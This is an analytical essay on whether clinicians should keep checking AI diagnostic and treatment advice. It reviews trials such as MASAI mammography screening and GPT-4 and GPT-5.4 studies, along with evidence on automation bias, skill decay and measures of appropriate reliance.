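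Workers who trust the AI too much look even faster. If they believe the error rate is a tenth of what it is, they can save about 12 minutes per task in the same example, but the errors they miss add about 45 minutes. Lijo's model assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one, so it probably overstates the value of checking. It also shows that someone has to check carefully before anyone can safely stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, an auditor would need to examine 352 drafts and find no errors.

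A reviewer who does harm by checking every case can still be useful by checking only the cases the software marks as doubtful. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases and marks 100 as doubtful, including 8 of the 10 errors. The reviewer from the table, checking only those 100, would correct about five errors and make about two right answers wrong.

How well this works depends on whether the software assigns low confidence to the cases it gets wrong, which its accuracy doesn't measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

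The doubtful cases may also be the ones people are least able to help with. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. When people saw the model's two best guesses, their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the questions the model had got right. On those it had got wrong, the gain was about 5 points and not statistically significant, and people adopted the wrong answer more often than not. A reviewer who gets only the hard cases can't be expected to keep the *c* they had on easy ones.

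### Plausible mistakes

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and she explained how they can hide a fault instead. A controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault holds the readings steady, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the fault is beyond control.

Mistakes by language models can also be hard to notice because a wrong diagnosis can be as well written as a right one. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, people put less effort into forming an alternative and so are more likely to accept it uncritically. This is plausible, but none of the studies in Sánchez's review tested directly whether fluent language makes automation bias worse.

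There is probably also a selection effect. Developers most easily find and fix mistakes that look wrong, and users report those first. As a system improves, the remaining errors may therefore become harder to recognise, which would lower *c* for a reviewer whose skill hasn't changed. A lawyer can find an invented court case by looking it up, but has to read a real case and understand the law to see that it doesn't quite support the argument.

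Software development offers some evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident in their checking but missed defects that produced no visible sign of failure. They ran generic checks instead of ones that would show whether this particular code was wrong. Knowing which check to run takes a good understanding of the task, and people without it may not realise that they have checked very little.

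Poor review can look conscientious. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on how people oversee AI agents, notes that someone can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgment. A hospital that recorded only whether a doctor opened and approved each recommendation would learn little about how well the doctor checked it.

### Leaving the hard cases to specialists

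Assistance may raise the skill some users need without raising it for everyone. A hospital could let most of its staff follow the software and send difficult cases to a few experts, much as family doctors already refer patients to specialists. The experts' work would get harder, but most people's would get easier, and the hospital might need less skill overall.

Bainbridge considered an arrangement in which operators only monitor the plant and call a supervisor when something looks wrong. She objected that the supervisor would be out of practice too. Her objection is a good one for a plant that rarely fails but weaker for a hospital, because a specialist who receives the difficult scans from ten clinics sees more of them than before and should get better at them.

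Her reply still applies to failures that are rare everywhere, such as the loss of the software. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that uses both an automated checker and human experts to find errors, and decides how much to spend on keeping the experts in practice. A better checker makes human skill less valuable on ordinary days, so the organization spends less on maintaining it.

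In the model's numerical example, an organization with a poor checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organization with the best checker detects 99.3% while the checker works, but it has stopped all routine practice and detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. These percentages come from assumed values, not a real organization. The example is useful because it shows how skill can be lost without complacency. The managers foresee the loss and accept it because the better checker still lowers their expected costs.

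Retraining after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. Gan and Gan calculate that if people lose a tenth of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, the organization has to start with 37% more skill than it needs.

Some regulators therefore require regular practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. An airline pilot needs to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A hospital could set similar minimums for its specialists, although it would have to pay for work that the software could do faster.

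Specialists can also become a bottleneck. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a large AI conference, where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The conference more than doubled its reviewers, partly by requiring authors to review. But the number of area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh conflicting reviews, grew by only 31.9%, so each had more papers to handle. Similarly, a hospital that buys more software may increase its output faster than its supply of people who can judge the hard cases.

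Referral could work well where the software marks doubtful cases, because the ordinary user then doesn't have to spot them. But when the software makes an error with high confidence, the case reaches the specialist only if the user questions the output.

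## The view that people should stop checking what machines do better

When doctors check software poorly, people who hold the third view would drop the check rather than train doctors to do it better. Where the software alone gets better results than a doctor working with it, they would hand the cases over to it entirely and let doctors spend their time on others.

Medical experiments give this view some support, because language models working alone have often matched or beaten doctors who could consult them. But most of those experiments used written cases. In the best-known example of AI and doctors dividing the work in actual care, a Swedish mammography trial, a radiologist still read every image.

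### Separate roles for doctors and AI

Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol make the moderate version of the argument. In a 2025 newspaper essay, excerpted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they warned that giving doctors AI tools doesn't automatically bring improvement. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists with AI assistance show both automation bias and "automation neglect", his term for something similar to algorithm aversion.

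Their remedy, which they set out in an editorial for the journal *Radiology*, is to stop having both parties do the same task. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways to do this:

- The AI goes first, for example by preparing a summary of the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist goes first and makes the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
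- The hospital allocates cases, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest.

A trauma centre might let AI go first on overnight chest X-rays but have the doctor go first when it teaches trainees. Only case allocation takes the doctor out of a decision altogether. According to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, Rajpurkar and Topol favour this arrangement, and one form of it lets AI rule out normal scans.

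The argument depends on people and software being good at different things. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that radiologists' errors often come from fatigue or distraction, while software tends to fail on unfamiliar kinds of cases or when it lacks context. Rajpurkar and Topol think current evidence supports neither full automation nor full integration of AI into the radiologist's reading, and they want hospitals to run pilot programmes and publish the results.

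Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues go much further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors working with or without it in five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

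They give two reasons why a human check would make things worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they found algorithm aversion in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, most strongly among experts. They also expect doctors who rely on AI to lose the skills needed to supervise it. Their example of where this leads is chess, where they say computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers by 2017. But a chess computer has complete information about the board, and players learn the result within hours, while a doctor may never learn whether a patient who didn't come back got better.

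Some of the comparisons cited for this view are lopsided. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 randomized trial is closer to ordinary care. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But adjusting a dose towards a measurable target is probably among the medical tasks best suited to a machine.

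The essay's co-author Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and another co-author, Vinod Khosla, has invested in it and in OpenAI. Emanuel is a partner at an investment firm with health-care holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. These interests are a good reason to look at the underlying studies, though they don't make the argument wrong. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people probably wouldn't, but their reluctance isn't evidence of which care works better.

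### When combining helps and when it hurts

The JAMA essay relies heavily on a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

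People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The direction depended on which one that was:

- Where people alone were better than AI alone, the combination was better than either (*g* = 0.46).
- Where AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment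 didn't test it.

The effect also depended on the task. Combining people and AI hurt performance when they chose between set options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to help when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19, although this could be chance). A diagnosis is closer to choosing between set options, while a treatment plan involves some choosing and some creating.

This is good evidence against the usual arrangement, in which a person gets advice from a better machine and then makes the final decision. It is much weaker evidence for dividing the work between them. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was slightly positive (*g* = 0.22), but the plausible range ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be harmful.

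The experiments also gave people little chance to become good checkers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Typically, people did about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with that feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), while in the others they tended to do worse (*g* = −0.17).

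Both estimates are uncertain, and the studies differed in other ways. The clearest pattern was for AI systems that explained their answers. Without feedback, people using these systems did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30) but still uncertain. If feedback made the difference, the remedy might be to train people to check better after all. This would be easier with mammograms, where a biopsy soon settles many suspicious cases, than with a treatment whose effects take years to appear.

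The JAMA essay cites as further support a later meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, in which teams of doctors and AI didn't outperform medical AI alone. But according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the meta-analysis also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other, which counts against two of Rajpurkar and Topol's arrangements.

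### Doctors with GPT-4

Three randomized trials compared doctors with and without GPT-4, and also scored GPT-4 alone. All three used written cases and scoring guides that gave points for sound reasoning as well as the right answer.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors, late 2023 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and other management decisions, 92 doctors, 2023–24 (averages) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
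| Diagnosis with a customized GPT-4, 70 doctors, 2024–25 (averages) | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |

The first row comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Doctors had an hour for up to six cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the doctors who used only conventional references. That estimate is also rough, with a range from 2 to 30 points, because the model was run only three times on the same six cases.

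The comparison between GPT-4 alone and doctors using it was somewhat uneven, because the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 before the trial, while 14 of the 50 doctors had used such a model once or never. GPT-4's 92% therefore partly reflects the researchers' skill at writing instructions. Much of the score was for listing evidence for and against each possibility, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 got 92% of diagnoses right.

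The gap almost disappeared in the second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked doctors what to do next for a patient, which can depend on the patient's circumstances. A doctor might order an immediate biopsy of a lump in the lung if the patient is unlikely to return, but choose repeated scans for someone with a short life expectancy. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher after adjustment than doctors without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as doctors using it, but the sample of its answers was so small that the true difference could be several points either way.

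The low scores don't indicate failure, because the guide listed every reasonable point and nobody could be expected to make them all. It also didn't penalise wrong answers, so longer answers could earn more points, which would favour GPT-4 and doctors who borrowed from it.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the diagnostic cases and scoring from the first trial but changed how doctors used the model. Their customized GPT-4 made its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Some doctors saw its assessment before giving their own, and others only afterwards. Both groups did clearly better than doctors using conventional references, and neither differed significantly from GPT-4 alone.

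This weakens the earlier trial's evidence for leaving the doctor out. GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both diagnostic trials, so most of the doctors' improvement probably came from a better way of working with it rather than a better model. The doctors in the later trial also had more experience with AI, which may have helped. But even with a well-designed tool, there was no sign that doctors raised the average score above what GPT-4 alone would have achieved.

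Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. One reason may be that the AI's second opinions weren't independent. When doctors went first, the model's list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen their answers. The researchers had told it to analyse the case by itself before considering the doctor's view. When doctors got the AI's opinion second, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

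### GPT-5.4 and the advice doctors left out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests a much newer model. Its cases are built from written questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. In April 2026 the researchers added a randomized trial with 101 US generalist doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

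Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in advance for how much good or harm they would do. The researchers used these ratings to calculate a plan's precision (*P*), the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, and its recall (*R*), the share of appropriate actions that it included. Actions with more serious consequences counted for more. The final score, called F1, combines the two:

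*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

Omissions lower the score sharply under this formula. A short plan with 90% precision and 40% recall scores 0.55, while a long one with 80% precision and 70% recall scores 0.75, even though a larger share of its recommendations are wrong. Doctors who keep their plans short out of habit will therefore score lower than a thorough machine, whether or not the shorter plans would leave patients worse off.

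Doctors scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems alone. When they used the model, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it, and they often left out good recommendations it had made. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4.

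This calculation supports the third view only in part. The doctors were poor judges of which advice to accept, and accepting all of it would have been better. But their own plans contained useful things that GPT-5.4 had missed, and these would have been lost if it had handled the cases alone. A hospital could instead collect both answers and merge them by a fixed rule. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments reliably beats either alone. The decision would then still draw on the doctor's skill, but the doctor wouldn't have to check the AI's answer.

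The study also gives a reason to be cautious about leaving any of these systems unsupervised. Depending on the model, following its plan could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a reader can't find by checking what the plan includes. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so a patient with no access to a specialist might still be better off with the AI.

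One remedy was to have another AI do the checking. Plans generally improved when a strong model made the final decision. Pairing models from different companies worked better than having a model review its own work, probably because the paired models' errors differed more. Supporters of the third view could therefore accept that a machine's work needs checking and still doubt that a person should do it.

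### How many radiologists read a mammogram

Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, considers better interpretation of medical images to be AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far. Reading images is also the work a hospital can most easily divide between AI and doctors, because screening programmes produce huge numbers of similar images and most are normal.

MASAI, a randomized trial in southern Sweden, tested such a division on about 106,000 women screened in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, the AI system Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial team, led by the Lund University radiologist Kristina Lång, published the detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 and the final results in *The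 Lancet* in 2026.

| Result | Standard reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Total readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with nearly the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment, matter because radiologists missed some of them at screening. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists but didn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

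Finding the extra cancers may also be less of a benefit than it seems. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. A few might never have caused harm, since part of the increase was in very early cancers that hadn't spread beyond the milk ducts.

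MASAI is strong evidence that software can safely decide which examinations need a second reader. It doesn't show that radiologists should stop checking, because a radiologist read every examination in the AI group and the trial had no group in which the AI read alone. The radiologists could also see the software's scores and marks, so the trial tested the division of work and the software's assistance together. The German researchers who studied Vara MG have so far only modelled the further step of leaving radiologists out of the apparently normal examinations.

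### Written cases and real patients

A doctor who meets a new patient has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. In a written case, someone else has already done this. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases took this part of diagnosis for granted. Good results on such cases are evidence that a model can do the last part of a doctor's job once it has been given the right facts.

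The work that comes before a diagnosis can be harder for a model than the diagnosis itself. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study that tested language models on 2,400 real cases. A model that diagnosed accurately didn't necessarily gather information well, interpret laboratory results correctly or follow treatment guidelines. Newer models may have improved at all of these, but a test that gives the model the facts wouldn't show it.

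Supporters can reply that AI is learning to gather information too. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated how AMIE, a Google system, drew out patients' complaints favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. But real patients may be harder to interview than people playing a part, particularly if they are confused, frightened or in pain.

Some evidence also comes from real medical records. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, correctly diagnosed 67% of emergency patients, compared with 50% to 55% for doctors, according to *OpenAI’s o1 correctly diagnosed 67% of ER patients*. But Slashdot's *In Real-World Test, an AI Model Did Better Than ER Doctors* includes the researchers' warning that the model worked from text alone, while doctors in practice also use images, sounds and a patient's manner. The study shows that o1 can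 make good use of notes, but someone still had to examine the patients and write those notes.

This suggests that a person could instead examine the patient and leave the diagnosis to the machine, but the two tasks are hard to separate because doctors examine patients with possible diagnoses in mind. A doctor who suspects appendicitis presses on a particular part of the abdomen, and the result affects what the doctor checks next. A less skilled person could follow the machine's instructions on where to press, but might not notice something important that the instructions didn't cover.

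Better decisions may also improve health less than the scores suggest. The physician Sumant Ranji made a similar point in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, drawing on hospitals' experience with improving quality. Most comparisons with AI alone measure only the care that doctors provide, not what happens to patients. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult measured both, and found better treatment plans but no significant difference in patients' short-term outcomes. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) estimates that a study might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on deaths and hospital stays.

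That trial also fits the third view in one respect, because the clinical officers often didn't follow sound advice. But the trial used an older model that never acted alone, and the newer GPT-5.4 study used written cases. Neither study can show whether a current model would do better in live care than a doctor who consults it.

The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) describes John Pandolfino, a specialist in diseases of the oesophagus, who has been handing patients with reflux over to AI because the wait to see him could be six months. He is developing another system to help less specialized doctors treat more severe cases, and expects to have to find different work once it outperforms people. Even an AI somewhat worse than he is could do a lot of good for patients who would otherwise have to wait months.

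### Dividing cases in a new hospital

A system that does well in one hospital may do worse in another, where patients are older, have different diseases or are scanned on different machines. Small changes in a description can also affect how well a system does. When Wu and colleagues altered details that shouldn't have affected the advice, every model they tested did worse.

Case allocation can guard against this, but only if the sorting works. Suppose the machine alone errs in 3% of ordinary cases and 23% of unusual ones, while a doctor with the machine errs in 6% and 10%. The table shows the errors in 1,000 cases at two hospitals.

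| Arrangement | 100 unusual cases | 400 unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 50 | 110 |
| Doctor with the machine on every case | 64 | 76 |
| Machine does the ordinary cases, doctor with the machine does the unusual ones | 37 | 58 |
| The same division, but half the unusual cases go to the machine by mistake | about 44 | 84 |

At the first hospital, the machine alone does better than a doctor using the machine, and dividing the cases is better still, even with poor sorting. Someone who had seen only these results could reasonably conclude that doctors should stop checking the ordinary cases. At the second hospital, the machine alone is the worst choice. Dividing the cases still works well there if the sorting is accurate, but if the sorting misses half the unusual cases, it is better to have a doctor look at every case.

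Some systems help with the sorting by leaving some cases unanswered. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes one for online urgent care that gave no recommendation in about a fifth of cases, although the researchers had limited the study to simple complaints. This is sensible, but it means that any comparison with doctors covers only the cases the AI answered. A clinic that adopted the system would still need doctors for the rest, which might be the hardest cases.

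Supporters can fairly say that no hospital should use another hospital's results to decide which cases to give the machine. Each hospital could test the machine on its own patients and keep testing after the switch. It would have to send a random sample of the machine's cases to doctors who couldn't see the machine's answers, then follow up the patients to find out who was right. This is far less work than checking every case, but it requires doctors who can still handle ordinary cases well without the machine after the hospital has stopped giving them those cases.

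## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

The three views lead to different predictions about wrong advice. If assistance lowers the skill a job needs, wrong advice should be rare, or obvious enough for a less trained person to spot. If assistance raises the skill needed, experts should catch mistakes that beginners miss. If people would do better to stop checking, even experts should catch too few mistakes to make up for the correct answers they override.

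In experiments, doctors often follow wrong advice. Experience usually makes this less likely, but very experienced doctors do it too. The harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether the doctors would have got those cases right by themselves.

### Early experiments with X-rays

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions falsely presented as coming from an AI system. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

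| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a study of a very accurate system might have found that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to give the right rating, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

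Someone who copied all 40 suggestions would have got 70% right. At the rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% right and very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists would have done better to copy every suggestion, and the very experienced ones' own judgment made almost no difference to their score on average.

These figures don't carry over to a hospital. As Sánchez points out, the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway.

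AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later, similar test by a British team led by Yan Chen, which used a commercial product's real mistakes. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the share that a typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these images slightly less intently, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is small next to the 32-point drop in detection, so readers may often have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

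The AI's false alarms did less harm. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly judged that there was no cancer 39% of the time, up from 21% without AI. This may be because the AI also gave each mark a suspicion score. On one normal mammogram, it made three marks with scores of only 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six without AI to two with it.

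Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether showing clinicians the reasons behind an AI's advice helps when the advice is wrong. In 2022 and early 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they saw predictions from a standard AI model, and for others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw images that highlighted what the model had responded to.

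Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations, and the difference between those two could easily be chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images openly showed the biased model using irrelevant features such as low bone density. The participants weren't radiologists, though, and may not have known what a sensible explanation would look like.

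In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without a model that gave a probability for each of 15 findings. Neither years of experience, specialising in the chest, nor familiarity with AI predicted how much a radiologist gained from the model.

Radiologists' unaided skill didn't predict how much they improved with AI either, though it can easily seem to. A radiologist who has bad luck on one set of X-rays will probably do better on the next, even if the AI is useless. If researchers use the same unaided scores to measure both skill and improvement, luck alone will make weak radiologists seem to gain more. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in their own data, and it disappeared when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another.

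Skill still mattered, because the radiologists who did best alone generally did best with the AI too. Similar overall gains for experts and beginners are compatible with what Dratsch and colleagues found, because an expert might resist wrong advice better than a beginner but benefit less from good advice.

Large AI errors made radiologists much less accurate in this study too. When the model's probability was off by more than 80 points out of 100, radiologists' estimates were about 17 points further from the truth than without AI. But only 371 estimates involved errors that large, compared with more than 176,000 in which the model was off by less than 20 points.

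### Experience, scepticism and judgment

Other studies that compared experience levels mostly agree with Dratsch and colleagues. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study of middle-ear infections, used an invented AI that was right 86% of the time. Medical students were the most likely both to follow it when it was wrong and to reject it when it was right, and the least experienced doctors came next. The most experienced doctors were the most accurate.

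In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, radiology residents assessed breast images with risk estimates from ChatGPT-4 Turbo, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The wrong estimates significantly lowered the accuracy of residents early in their training but had little effect on the accuracy of advanced residents.

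A doctor can also avoid bad advice by rejecting more advice, which takes no expertise. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, another 2026 study, specialists and residents diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its answer 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. When professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents. The samples are small, but the results don't show that the professors were better at choosing which advice to reject.

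People may also sense that advice is doubtful and take it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The researchers contrast this with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly kept their own answers. Dermatologists looking at skin images probably have firmer opinions of their own.

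Clinicians' confidence isn't a reliable warning that the AI is wrong either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong, but their confidence didn't track whether the software was right.

Medical training may give doctors no protection against an AI's errors when a task doesn't draw on medical knowledge. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments with an invented disease, in which an AI had wrongly labelled patients as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well in both groups, and in the other it didn't work at all. Doctors still judged it more effective in the "highly sensitive" group, much as lay people had in an earlier study. This is worrying evidence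 about how doctors reason from results, but weak evidence about expertise in real diseases, where a doctor would have some idea of what to expect.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Training in how AI fails might help doctors resist its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

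The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o, the same OpenAI model that the clinical officers in Nairobi used. Half the doctors got its recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians graded each doctor's reasoning without knowing the doctor's group.

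Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (plausible range 8 to 20). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger for doctors who read the flawed advice.

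The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point gap may come from the good advice that the second group didn't get in three of its cases, rather than from bad advice that misled them. The trial can't separate the two. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, tested whether a warning signal reduces the harm from bad advice.

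### Measuring appropriate reliance

To find out whether a doctor uses advice well, researchers need the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the doctor's final answer. The most useful cases are disagreements in which one of the two is right. They give two rates:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer.
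- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept their own answer.

A doctor with perfect judgment would score 100% on both. One who accepts everything would score 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR. More generally, a doctor who gives in to a fixed share *p* of conflicting advice, whether or not it is right, has a RAIR of *p* and an RSR of 1 − *p*. The two then add up to exactly 1, so a simple measure of how well someone tells good advice from bad is

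*D = RAIR + RSR − 1*

which is 0 for a doctor who can't tell them apart and 1 for one who always can.

Researchers don't all define appropriate reliance in this way. Suppose the doctor and the AI are both wrong, but the doctor then thinks again and finds the right answer. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, this would count as appropriate reliance under one scheme, be left out of another and be classed as "beneficial under-reliance" in a third. There has been little research on which of these measures are valid across fields.

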